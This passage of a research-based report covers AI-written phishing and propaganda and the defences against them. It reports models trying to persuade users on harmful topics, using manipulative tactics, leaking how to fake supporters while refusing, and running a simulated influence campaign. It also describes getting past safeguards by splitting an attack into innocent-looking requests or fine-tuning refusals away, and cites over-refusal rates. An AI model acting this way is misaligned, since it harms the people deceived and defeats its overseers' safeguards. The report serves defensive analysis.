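The test is harsher in one respect than most real attacks, because a propagandist would disguise only the fake articles. The researchers also rewrote the real ones in tabloid style, so the drop in F1 includes false alarms about real news. The test may also overstate SheepDog's performance, because GPT-3.5 wrote both its training versions and the test articles. When the researchers used Llama 2 for the training versions instead, the score on LUN fell from 85.6 to 81.9, which suggests that using the same model explains only a little of the gain.

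Even a classifier that ignores style has only the article to go on, so it can still miss a calm and plausible falsehood.

### AI-text detectors look for statistical patterns

A language model writes by choosing probable tokens, so its text tends to be more predictable than a person's. Some detectors measure this by using another model to calculate how surprising each token is. Others are trained on large numbers of human and machine texts to recognize differences, including in phrasing and punctuation. Both kinds accumulate evidence over many words, so a long essay is easier to judge than a two-line email. A prompt that changes the style can also change the patterns that detectors look for.

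The best detectors are now very good at recognizing text that a model wrote in full. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested them on more than 36,000 documents such as essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general model given only a prompt, each caught about 97% of these fully model-written texts. Out of 9,687 human texts, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one. In 2024, GPT-4o was right about who wrote the prose only 55% of the time.

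One of the paper's authors works for Pangram, but other researchers have also found low error rates. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither Pangram nor its competitor GPTZero flagged any of 200 human texts. But a sample of that size can't rule out a false-positive rate of 1%, which would matter a great deal to a mail provider.

These results may not carry over to phishing. Desai and colleagues used documents that averaged 751 words, much longer than a typical phishing email or social media post, and they don't list emails among the kinds of text they used. Accuracy also fell when a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or polished the prose. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, judged authorship correctly for 81% of these texts, compared with 96.5% of texts produced entirely by a model.

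Light editing causes the most confusion. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested two detectors on research paper abstracts, as published and after a model lightly edited them. The table shows the share each detector flagged as AI.

| Abstracts | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–15, as published | 0% | 0% |
| 2013–15, lightly edited by a model | 64% | 38% |
| 2023–25, as published | 14.9% | 8.9% |
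| 2023–25, lightly edited by a model | 80% | 49% |

Nobody can say how many of the flags in the third row are mistakes, since the scientists may have used AI themselves. The flags in the second and fourth rows are correct if detectors are meant to flag any text a model has touched, but wrong if they are meant to flag only text that a person didn't write. In the same study, the detectors caught fewer than 4% of the model-rewritten abstracts after these had been run through software for making AI text look human.

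A user can make a detector stricter, but only by accepting more false alarms. GPTZero labels each text as human, mixed or AI and gives a confidence level. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when mixed labels and low-confidence results were counted as AI use. Detectors also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared an older version of Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, and the two gave different results for 118.

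Some researchers have built detectors specifically for machine-written phishing. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (2025) reports 96% accuracy for one based on writing style, but Teesside University notes that the dataset had only 63 emails and that a single model wrote the phishing.

Such a detector can do much worse when a different model writes the emails. Gutierrez, Villegas-Ch and Govea (2026), in *Cross-model evaluation of phishing detectors against LLM-generated emails*, trained detectors on phishing from one model and tested them on phishing from another, and F1 fell by 28 percentage points. The detectors still gave machine-written emails higher scores than human ones, but the cut-off for flagging an email was in the wrong place. After the researchers adjusted it using a small sample from the new model, the loss was only 4 points.

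That is encouraging for a defender who notices the change and can collect examples. But every email in the test was phishing, so the detectors learned to tell human-written phishing from machine-written phishing, not phishing from genuine email. Of the 5,000 human emails, 3,000 came from collections dating from 2007 and 2008, so the detectors may have learned partly to recognise old emails.

Investigators might also want to know which model wrote a text, so they can ask its developer for help. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 named the right company for almost all texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 35% of those from eight other developers. It attributed most texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Claude. If a propagandist used Kimi K3, investigators could therefore contact the wrong company.

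### Watermarks need the developer's help

A detector can look for a *watermark*, a pattern that the developer added on purpose, rather than for accidental patterns. In one common design, the software that picks each token uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into two halves, differently at every step, and slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can count how many tokens came from the favoured halves.

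In a 200-token text written by a person, about 100 tokens will fall in the favoured halves by chance, and very rarely more than 120. If the watermark raises the share to 70%, a model's text of the same length will have about 140, which a human text would almost never reach. With only 20 tokens, the same watermark gives about 14. Around 6% of human texts that short would have at least as many, so a watermark is weak evidence about a one-line message.

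The bigger limitation is that a watermark is present only if whoever runs the model adds it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model controls the software that picks the tokens and has no reason to mark a scam. When a company does add a watermark, others can check for it only if the company shares the key or offers a checking service. Editing the text afterward also weakens the watermark.

Even an intact watermark shows only that a model wrote the text. A different kind of mark could show what the user asked for. Chen, Wu and colleagues describe such a method in *Paladin* (2025), which modifies a model so that it puts a hidden tag in the text when a prompt asks for phishing. A filter can then detect the tag. A legitimate reminder from a dentist would carry no tag. But this also depends on the developer, and on the model recognising a request for phishing.

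### Why finding machine text doesn't find fraud

In an invented example, a mail provider scans a million messages, of which 1,000 are phishing. Language models wrote 500 of the phishing messages and helped write 300,000 of the legitimate ones. The provider's AI-text detector catches 95% of the messages written wholly or partly by a model and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| Kind of message | Number | Flagged |
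|---|---|---|
| Phishing, written by a model | 500 | 475 |
| Phishing, written by a person | 500 | 5 |
| Legitimate, written with a model's help | 300,000 | 285,000 |
| Legitimate, written by a person | 699,000 | 6,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 292,470 |

The detector flags about 292,000 messages, of which 480 are phishing. That is 1 in 609, hardly better than the 1 in 1,000 the provider would find by picking messages at random. The detector also misses more than half of the phishing messages.

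A more accurate AI-text detector would hardly help. Even a perfect one would flag 300,500 messages, and only 1 in 601 would be phishing. The problem is that the provider is screening for AI text instead of phishing. A phishing detector with the same error rates as the provider's AI-text detector would flag 10,940 messages, of which 950, or about 1 in 12, would be phishing. If its false-positive rate were 0.1%, nearly half of the flagged messages would be phishing.

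Knowing whether a person or an AI wrote a text is just as poor a guide to whether it is propaganda. Newspapers use AI widely and rarely tell their readers, so an AI-written article may well be ordinary news. When the Russian operators behind the Burke Institute filled their website with other people's articles, an AI-text detector could have classified most of them as human-written.

Whether a machine wrote a text matters more when the lie is that a person wrote it. The studio that ran dating apps with Claude playing most of the characters told its customers that everyone was human, so proof that a machine wrote the messages would also have proved the deception.

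### Asking what the message is for

A general language model can judge what an email is meant to get the reader to do, whoever wrote it. In *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025) found that existing models could detect phishing this way and sort it by type.

Heiding and colleagues tested two models from 2024 on 381 emails. Each model gave every email a suspicion score, and the researchers counted scores above 50% as a flag.

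| Emails | Number | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing by models, for real people | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| Phishing by models, for invented people | 250 | 100% | 18% |
| Ordinary phishing | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Phishing by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |

Claude caught 97.25% of the phishing overall, while GPT-4o caught about a quarter. Claude caught all the emails that models had written, including the kind that 54% of human recipients clicked. It missed some ordinary phishing emails, which the researchers had expected to be easy to catch.

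The zero in the last row is based on only 18 legitimate emails, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%. In the invented example above, even a 1% rate would mean nearly 10,000 false alarms.

The sender's address, as well as the wording, may have helped Claude detect the phishing emails. The researchers sent them from their own domain, so both Claude and the human participants often cited the address as a reason for suspicion. That clue would be missing if an attacker wrote from a colleague's hijacked account.

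The result also depends on the prompt. In a smaller test, models did better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its purpose was. The paper says in one place that asking about suspicion didn't increase false alarms, but in another that some models, such as Mistral's, raised a great many when asked this way. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that models acting as email assistants could fail more than 97% of the time under system prompts optimised to make them fail. A company that adds such an assistant should therefore test it with the exact system prompt it will use.

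Cost is less of an obstacle to screening emails with language models. Heiding and colleagues put it at $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails, and estimate that most models would already prevent losses larger than what they cost to run.

### What still gives an attack away

A phishing email still has to include a request, however well a model writes it. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.9 million phishing emails that people and companies reported between June 2025 and June 2026. The stories varied widely, with the most common kind, promotions, making up only 21.3%, but 73% of the emails contained the same request, to visit a web page.

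A filter can check the link in such an email without considering the wording. That check doesn't cover the 18.2% of emails whose only request was for something else, such as a phone call, a reply or a payment in cryptocurrency. Another 4.1% combined several requests, so blocking the link would leave the victim with another way to respond. In fake invoices, the most common request was for a call. Park and colleagues suggest that filters should also treat phone numbers, wallet addresses and reply addresses as evidence. They should also read attachments, since the whole story was often in a PDF, with little in the email itself.

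The sender's identity is another weak point for the attacker. About two thirds of the emails impersonated a company or a government body, most often PayPal. A model can copy PayPal's tone, but it can't send the email from PayPal's servers, and software can check where an email came from. That check doesn't help when the attacker controls a genuine account, or when the message doesn't impersonate anyone in particular, as in most extortion and romance scams.

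Park and colleagues' figures cover phishing that somebody noticed and reported, so they may underrepresent the most carefully tailored emails. They also provide little information about slow frauds such as romance-baiting, in which the request for money comes late.

Propaganda may contain no link or request to check, and the strongest evidence is often how the accounts posting it behave as a group. Many of the New Mexico comments, for example, came from the same internet addresses. A social media platform can also compare when accounts were created, when they post and whose posts they share. Readers and outside researchers see much less of this, and an office that collects public comments will have only the text unless it records where each comment came from.

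## What can model developers do, and how well does it work?

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, give it standing instructions, and ban people who misuse it. Some leading models now refuse nearly every openly harmful request. They refuse less reliably when someone splits a harmful project into ordinary-looking tasks, and much of what fraudsters and propagandists ask for looks ordinary. Developers can catch some of this misuse by monitoring activity across a whole account, but only on models they run themselves.

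### One text, two purposes

A plumber and a fraudster posing as that plumber may ask a model for the same polite email about an overdue invoice. The request doesn't show who will send the email or where its payment link will lead, so the model has no basis for refusing only the fraudster.

A model can ask what a requested text is for. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier than previous models, sometimes before starting work. Asking should stop people who carelessly reveal a harmful purpose, but a fraudster can lie about who they are.

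Refusing every request that could serve manipulation would mostly hurt honest people. If one in 1,000 requests for a payment reminder came from a fraudster, a blanket refusal would turn away 999 businesses to stop one email the fraudster could write by hand. People whose honest work resembles manipulation would lose the most. A charity may have a donor who will double every gift made before midnight, so its appeal has a real deadline. A campaigner needs speeches that stir people. A security trainer needs convincing fake phishing emails, because clumsy ones would teach employees to look for the wrong signs.

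Developers measure *over-refusal*, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives test results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The model declined none of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects when it had no system prompt, and 0.34% in Anthropic's own app, which adds safety instructions. In a test of political even-handedness, it refused 2.1% of prompts, compared with 5.1% for the earlier Mythos 5. Campaigners would notice those refusals most. There are no separate figures for fundraisers or security trainers.

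The closest evidence for model developers is a test of cybersecurity requests to Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic ran 61 malicious prompts and 61 legitimate or dual-use ones, 10 times each.

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate requests not helped |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 3.1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 1.6% |

Sonnet 5 refused about 7 more malicious requests per hundred than Opus 5, but it failed about ten times as many legitimate users. Mythos 5.1 refused nearly as many malicious requests as Sonnet 5 and failed half as many legitimate users, so a better model can ease the trade-off. Malicious requests for persuasive text may be harder to identify, though, because the purpose of a payment reminder isn't clear from its text, as the purpose of code often is.

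### Instructions and training against propaganda

Jose and colleagues, who found using classifiers that three models readily wrote propaganda, had also tried the same request on other models. OpenAI's GPT-4, o1 and o3 refused, as did Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but OpenAI's GPT-4o complied. A business that switched from GPT-4 to the newer GPT-4o could have lost this safeguard without noticing.

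The researchers then tried the easiest defence, a system prompt instructing GPT-4o to be factual and not to produce propaganda. When the user asked for propaganda, the classifier still labelled 99% of the articles as propaganda, the same share as before.

Safety instructions seem to work better on newer models. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of clearly harmful requests across all subjects. With the system prompt from Anthropic's app, that rose to 99.53%, which cut failures from about 5.3% to 0.5%. The experiments on older and newer models used different requests and instructions, so the model's age may not be the only reason for the contrast. Someone who pays for direct access to a model also writes their own system prompt and can leave out the safety instructions.

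Jose and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 in three ways, using 1,000 pairs of articles they had assembled. Each pair contained a propagandistic and a neutral argument for the same thesis.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model on only the neutral articles, which makes it more likely to produce similar text, even when asked for propaganda. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses both articles in each pair and trains the model to favour the neutral one over the propaganda more strongly than before.

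*Odds ratio preference optimisation* (ORPO) combines the two. The model learns to imitate the neutral article and is penalised when the propaganda is too likely by comparison. Suppose the model gives the tokens of the neutral article a typical probability of 0.5 and those of the propaganda 0.6. The odds are 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 1, for the neutral article and 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, for the propaganda. The odds ratio is therefore 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67, and training increases it.

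The researchers then asked each version for propaganda on 250 new theses.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles classed as propaganda | Propaganda techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

All three methods worked well on this test. With 250 articles, the gap between 14% and 10% could be due to chance, but ORPO also left far fewer propaganda techniques in the text. Much of the remaining 10% to 14% may be false alarms, since the classifier had flagged 14.4% of the original model's neutral articles. Two people read 50 of the ORPO articles, and one judged 49 of them not to be propaganda, while the other judged that none of them were.

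Training a model to answer requests for propaganda with neutral prose might also make its charity appeals and campaign speeches dull, but Jose and colleagues report no test of that. They also used one plain request, so the results don't show how the models would respond to someone who kept rewording it.

### Arguing for harmful ideas

A model that refuses to help with a crime may still promote it. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Attempt to Persuade Eval to test this. Like the test by Chang and colleagues, it has a simulated user who doubts each of 600 claims and a model that judges the replies, but here a system prompt tells the tested model to persuade the user. The eval counts any attempt to persuade, whether or not it would succeed.

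GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of 100 plainly harmful topics, such as committing violence, but refused every time researchers asked it to help carry out the same acts. Its refusal training probably included many more requests for practical help than requests for arguments.

The judge agreed with human labels on 84% of a sample chosen to include many difficult cases. GPT-4o's rate stayed between 56% and 74% when different models played the user and the judge. Models from the same company again differed a lot, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused almost all the harmful topics.

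Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, repeated the test on models from late 2025.

| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 59% | GPT-5.1: near 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: about 30% | Claude Opus 4.5: near 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 35% | Gemini 3 Pro: about 90% |

Two companies had nearly eliminated their models' attempts to persuade on extreme topics, so doing this is technically possible. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, however, still tried to persuade on 75% of these topics after the researchers removed the parts of the prompt that described a research study and urged the model to try hard. A setting that made it reason for longer cut the rate to about 25%. The rate also rose and fell between earlier Gemini releases, so a business can't assume that the next version of a model will be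 at least as cautious.

Even the cautious models consistently refused only extreme requests. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 declined to promote conspiracy theories only 15% to 20% of the time. Conspiracy theories are more useful to an influence operation than open calls to torture people, so near-zero compliance with extreme requests is little evidence that a model would refuse to write propaganda.

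Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, looked at what models do after they accept an unethical task. They gave eight models from 2024 or earlier 472 such tasks, including financial scams, to carry out in simulated conversations. Another model scored each conversation for 15 unethical tactics, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most tasks but used these tactics heavily in the ones it accepted.

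This comparison is not very reliable, because each model's score covers only the tasks it accepted, and Claude accepted a different set from the others. Claude was also the judge, although people who checked its verdicts found 92.6% of them accurate. Better evidence comes from 100 ethically neutral tasks, which gave the models little reason to refuse. On these tasks, Claude scored 1.29 for manipulative emotional appeals, compared with 0.47 for Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers told the models about the target's vulnerabilities, Claude's score rose to 1.77 and Llama's to 1.07.

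The targets were all simulated, and the models are now old. But the result suggests a risk for honest businesses that feed customer profiles to a sales assistant. If a profile describes a customer as anxious or lonely, the assistant might use that without being asked.

### When each task looks harmless

Anthropic's system card includes a newer test that is closer to how propagandists work. It has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each, in which a simulated user gradually reveals a deceptive purpose while asking for help with tasks such as editing copy, classifying posts, structuring data and debugging code. Partial help towards a harmful result counts as a failure.

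According to Anthropic, the model handled one social media campaign sensibly. It helped with the legitimate messages but declined to create the posting schedule and account histories that would have passed the accounts off as independent people. In other conversations, it started helping before establishing what the user wanted, or agreed to something it had already refused.

In tests about elections, Mythos 5.1 declined 99.67% of single harmful requests and answered all the harmless ones. Longer conversations were harder, and it behaved appropriately throughout only 90% of them. Adding the app's system prompt made no clear difference (88%). In one conversation, the model kept refusing to make a list of invented supporters, but its explanations described how someone could make one.

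A user who never reveals the purpose is even harder to stop. Contractors spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1's safeguards against cyberattacks. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal, but in 10 sessions the contractors split an attack into requests that looked defensive or educational, each of which Anthropic's rules allowed. Four of those sessions led to a working attack, though only with help from a second, less capable model. Propaganda should be easier to split up than a cyberattack, because translating an article or shortening a post is useful by itself.

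### Watching accounts instead of prompts

A developer can also look at all the requests from an account together. A single request for a plumber's payment reminder isn't suspicious. But if the same user then asks for reminders from 30 other firms, a parcel company and a bank, and needs the replies translated from a language they never write in, the requests together look like fraud.

Weak signs of fraud can add up over many requests. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a fraudster, and a certain kind of request is twice as common from fraudsters as from honest users. After one such request, the chance that the account is fraudulent is about 1 in 5,000. If the account made 15 such requests, and each was independent evidence of the same strength, the odds would double 15 times and the chance would rise to about 77%.

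In practice, a customer's requests aren't independent evidence of misuse, because a debt-collection agency would also ask for many payment reminders. Investigators therefore need different kinds of evidence, such as payment details shared between accounts or an instruction to hide the writer's nationality. They also have to analyse customers' conversations, which reduces those customers' privacy.

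This kind of investigation uncovered many of the operations that Anthropic and OpenAI have described, including a dating-app scheme that no single conversation revealed. Anthropic says it used lessons from its cases to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Refusal tests don't measure this protection. The figures in Anthropic's system card, for example, don't reflect the effect of the live monitoring and later investigations that apply to real users.

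Account monitoring also has limits. It often detects misuse only after the model has written some of the text. An operator can divide the work between accounts or companies, and OpenAI notes that some operators use different models at different stages. The account may also belong to someone else. In one hacking case Anthropic described, criminals stole a company's API key, a code that lets software use the company's account, and ran further attacks with it for about three weeks.

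With an open-weight model, the developer has no accounts to monitor. Users can also train away the model's refusals, or keep using an old version after a safer one is released. Companies that keep their models private face a milder form of the problem when they let customers fine-tune them. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service, and its refusal rate on the plainly harmful topics fell from 9–39%, depending on the topic, to 2% or less. But OpenAI can at least inspect the training examples and close the customer's account.

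In a small course project in January 2026, Begmuratov found that four open-weight models tried to promote 85% to 100% of 100 conspiracy theories. The leading commercial models also promoted most conspiracy theories. He also found that small models' safety training worked less well in Uzbek, a language with relatively little training text. If this is common, refusal rates measured in English overstate the protection that speakers of such languages get.

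### When manipulation counts as a severe risk

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. These frameworks differ greatly in how they treat manipulation.

| Framework | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | A model that could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm |
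| Anthropic, *Frontier Compliance Framework* | Tier 1: a model that can automate more than half the infrastructure steps of an influence campaign. Tier 2: a model that can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can win and exploit people's trust |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Persuasion until April 2025, when OpenAI removed it |

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. According to Future AGI, a company that sells AI testing tools, the current version of the framework dates from April 2026 and includes harmful manipulation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes the threshold as exploratory. The threshold doesn't define how large a change in beliefs counts as substantial, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a model has crossed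 it.

Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro attempted manipulation more often than earlier models but found no evidence that it was more successful. Kowal and colleagues point out that the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the margins of error were too wide to establish whether the model had become more effective. They think it probably had, but the data are also consistent with no change. The later study by Akbulut and colleagues tested only Gemini 3 Pro, so it can't be used to compare the model with earlier ones.

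Anthropic's tiers are more specific. The company tests for them by having a version of the model with reduced safety training run a simulated campaign over several weeks. The campaign takes place on invented social media platforms that ban accounts and limit posting. In one scenario the model tries to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it inflames divisions between social groups. The scores below are out of 32.

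| Model, with reduced safety training | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was far from able to run a campaign by itself, and found that the fully trained version refused to try. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored in the Tier 2 range. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because the model scored close to the test's maximum and its targets were other copies of Claude, not people.

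That is a fair description of the evidence, since a simulated user can't show whether a real person would come to trust the model. But the test can no longer confirm or rule out the ability it was meant to detect, and the next model will probably score as high or higher. Anthropic needs a harder test, preferably one with human volunteers and harmless goals.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, saying the framework should cover only certain severe risks. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and requires that the harm be sudden or irreversible. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its *Model Spec*, by banning the use of its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and by investigating misuse.

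There is a good case for relying on account investigations and a ban on campaigning instead of a framework that can delay a model's release. Propaganda usually works slowly, and account investigations have stopped real operations. But investigations begin once people are already using the model, and the ban shuts out honest campaigners along with dishonest ones.

None of these thresholds seems designed for ordinary fraud. A model that helped thousands of criminals each steal a few hundred dollars might never reach them, so protection against phishing depends mainly on refusals and account bans.

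### What European law adds

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm, either by using subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques or by exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or hardship. The ban seems to fit a chatbot that manipulates its own users better than it fits a phishing email sent by a person, who is already breaking fraud laws.

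The harm requirement is also hard to test before a model's release. Akbulut and colleagues note that causing volunteers significant harm would be unethical, so experiments can measure only mild effects, such as volunteers giving up part of a small bonus. They add that many small harms to individuals could amount to a large harm to society, which a test of each person's losses might miss.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* applies earlier in a model's life. Developers of the most capable models can voluntarily use it to show that they comply with the Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, lists four risks that a developer must always assess: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. It defines harmful manipulation as "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs"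 aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

Under this template, the developer must assess the risk before it puts a model on the market, keep monitoring afterwards, and define at least one risk level beyond what its current models can do. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it still has to assess manipulation for the European market even though its own framework no longer covers persuasion.

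## What protects people once the text has been sent?

The most dependable defences work even when the victim believes the message. For example, if a sign-in method works only on the genuine website, attackers can't use a convincing phishing page to steal the login. Sender checks and staff training are less reliable, because they leave more to the recipient's judgement. Propaganda needs other defences, since it can succeed without anyone signing in or paying.

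### Sign-in that a fake page can't capture

Users log in by typing a password into a website, so a fake website can collect it. A one-time code helps less than it might seem, because the fake site can pass both the password and the code to the real site within seconds, letting the attacker take over the account.

A *passkey* replaces the password with a pair of mathematically linked keys. Bhardwaj and Sastry (2026), in *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild*, describe how it works:

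1. The user's phone or computer creates the two keys. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to the website.
2. When the user signs in, the website sends a challenge, which is a piece of data to sign.
3. The device checks the user's fingerprint, face or PIN, then signs the challenge with the private key.
4. The website checks the signature with the public key and lets the user in.

Each passkey works only for the web address that created it. If a user follows a link to g00gle.com, the device refuses to sign, even if the user hasn't noticed the zeros. A draft standard from NIST, quoted in the FIDO Alliance's *NIST on phishing resistance*, requires this kind of protection to work "without reliance on the vigilance of the subscriber". (The FIDO Alliance is an industry body that promotes passkeys.)

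A user who has only a passkey can still click on a phishing link, but has no password to enter on the page it opens.

Attacks on passkeys themselves are possible but difficult. Berladskyy and Aßmuth built two in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (2026). One used a corrupted device that created keys the attacker already knew, and the other changed which websites the victim's browser trusted. Both took substantial effort and resources, and neither would work with a persuasive email alone.

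It is easier for an attacker to avoid the passkey altogether. Bhardwaj and Sastry surveyed the 100,000 most popular websites and found that most of those with passkeys also offer passwords, so a fake page can steer the user back to the password. Authsignal, a company that sells sign-in technology, quotes a paper in which the NCSC says it expects such attacks to increase. A website can prevent them by removing the password option, but then it needs another way to help people who lose their devices.

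Whitehouse, David C and James L (2025), in *Passkeys*, warn that attackers will turn to that recovery process, targeting account resets by email, phone or chat. They add that passkeys work poorly for some people, such as those who share a phone or rely on library computers. For reasons like these, the NCSC wasn't ready to recommend passkeys for every service in January 2025. By April 2026 it was recommending them wherever a service supports them, in *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* (2026).

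### Confirming a payment another way

A passkey can't protect someone who willingly sends money. In business email compromise, for example, a fraudster may pose as a supplier and ask the customer to pay into a new bank account. The customer can defeat this by checking the request through a second channel:

1. An employee who receives new bank details treats them as unconfirmed, however ordinary the email looks.
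2. The employee calls the supplier on a number from an old contract or invoice, and never one from the email.
3. The supplier reads out its account number, and the employee compares it with the one in the email.
4. A second employee approves the change before any money moves.

Calling the supplier on a known number to check an emailed payment request works however well the email is written, because the fraudster would also have to control the supplier's phone. An incoming call doesn't give the same protection, since the fraudster may be the caller and can imitate a voice. Banks in Britain and the euro area also compare the payee's name with the name on the account, but this doesn't help if the fraudster has given the victim the account's real name.

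Asking victims to confirm a payment works poorly when they trust the fraudster. Someone who has spent two months falling in love with a fraudster will tell the bank that the payment is genuine, and believe it. A conversation with a friend or relative may help more, unless the fraudster has discouraged it, as the fake law firms in Cambodia did.

### Checking who sent an email

Email was designed without any check on the sender's address, so anyone could write any address in the "From" line. A bakery could, for example, receive a fake invoice that appeared to come from its flour mill. Three later standards deal with this.

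| Standard | What the bakery's email provider checks |
|---|---|
| SPF (Sender Policy Framework) | Whether the server that sent the email is on a list published by the domain that handles returned mail |
| DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) | Whether the email carries a valid digital signature from a domain, which also shows that nobody has changed the signed parts |
| DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) | Whether at least one of these checks passed for the same domain that appears in the "From" line, and what the domain's owner wants done if neither did |

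DMARC is needed because the first two checks can pass for a domain that the reader never sees. A fraudster could send the invoice from their own server, pass SPF for their own domain and still write the mill's address in the "From" line. DMARC detects this mismatch. The mill can ask other providers to reject such emails, send them to the spam folder or deliver them, though the last option doesn't protect anyone by itself.

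These standards confirm a message's domain but don't show whether the domain's owner is honest. A fraudster can register a domain that differs from the mill's by one letter and pass all three checks. Many email programs also display the sender's name more prominently than the address, so a fraudster can put the mill's name beside an unrelated address.

Email authentication checks don't help when a fraudster takes over a real account, because the email comes from the right server with a valid signature. Passkeys make such takeovers less likely, and calling to confirm an invoice can still reveal that it is false.

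### What training achieves

Many organisations send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested this training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health.

The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups and sent everyone one fake email a month for eight months in 2023. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error message. In the other four groups, people who clicked saw a training page that was either static or interactive, and gave either general advice or advice about the email they had just received. The table averages the published click rates for the ten emails used.

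| Group | Average click rate |
|---|---|
| No training page | 13.8% |
| General advice, static | 12.2% |
| General advice, interactive | 11.9% |
| Advice about the email, static | 12.0% |
| Advice about the email, interactive | 12.1% |

Training lowered the click rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points, preventing about one click in eight. The choice of email mattered far more. Across all groups, 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password and 30.8% clicked on one about holiday policy. A company that sends an easy-to-spot email after a harder one could therefore see a large fall in clicks and wrongly credit its training.

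The effect was small partly because few people received much training. Typically, about 10% of recipients clicked on a given email, and only they saw the training page. More than half of them left within 10 seconds, and fewer than 24% completed the training. People who finished interactive sessions were 19% less likely to click on later emails, but this may be because conscientious people are both more likely to finish and less likely to click.

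The employees also had to take an annual security course. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently someone had completed it and whether they clicked. By the end of the eight months, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

The trial could have missed some benefits of training. Trained employees may have warned colleagues in the control group, which would narrow the difference between the groups. The control group also received the fake emails, so the trial can't show whether the emails alone make people more careful. It measured clicks but not reports to the security team, and one early report can protect everyone else.

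Czybik and colleagues, who tested automatically tailored emails at a German university, recommend including personalised phishing in training. This would show people a threat that generic examples don't resemble, but the researchers didn't test whether it works. The hospital trial tailored only the advice, which did no better than general advice. A fair test would randomly assign some employees to train on personalised emails and others on generic ones, then send everyone new personalised emails.

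Francia and colleagues found that wrong details make people suspicious, but an attacker can correct those with better research. It therefore seems more useful to train people in a habit, such as confirming unexpected requests by phone, than to train them to look for mistakes.

Czybik and colleagues also recommend reducing the public information that can be linked to an email address. Judging by their click rates for generic and tailored emails, this might prevent up to 4 clicks per 100 emails sent to people who have such information online. The benefit would probably be smaller, because an attacker could search for a name instead of an address. Universities also have good reasons to publish staff contact details, which students and journalists need.

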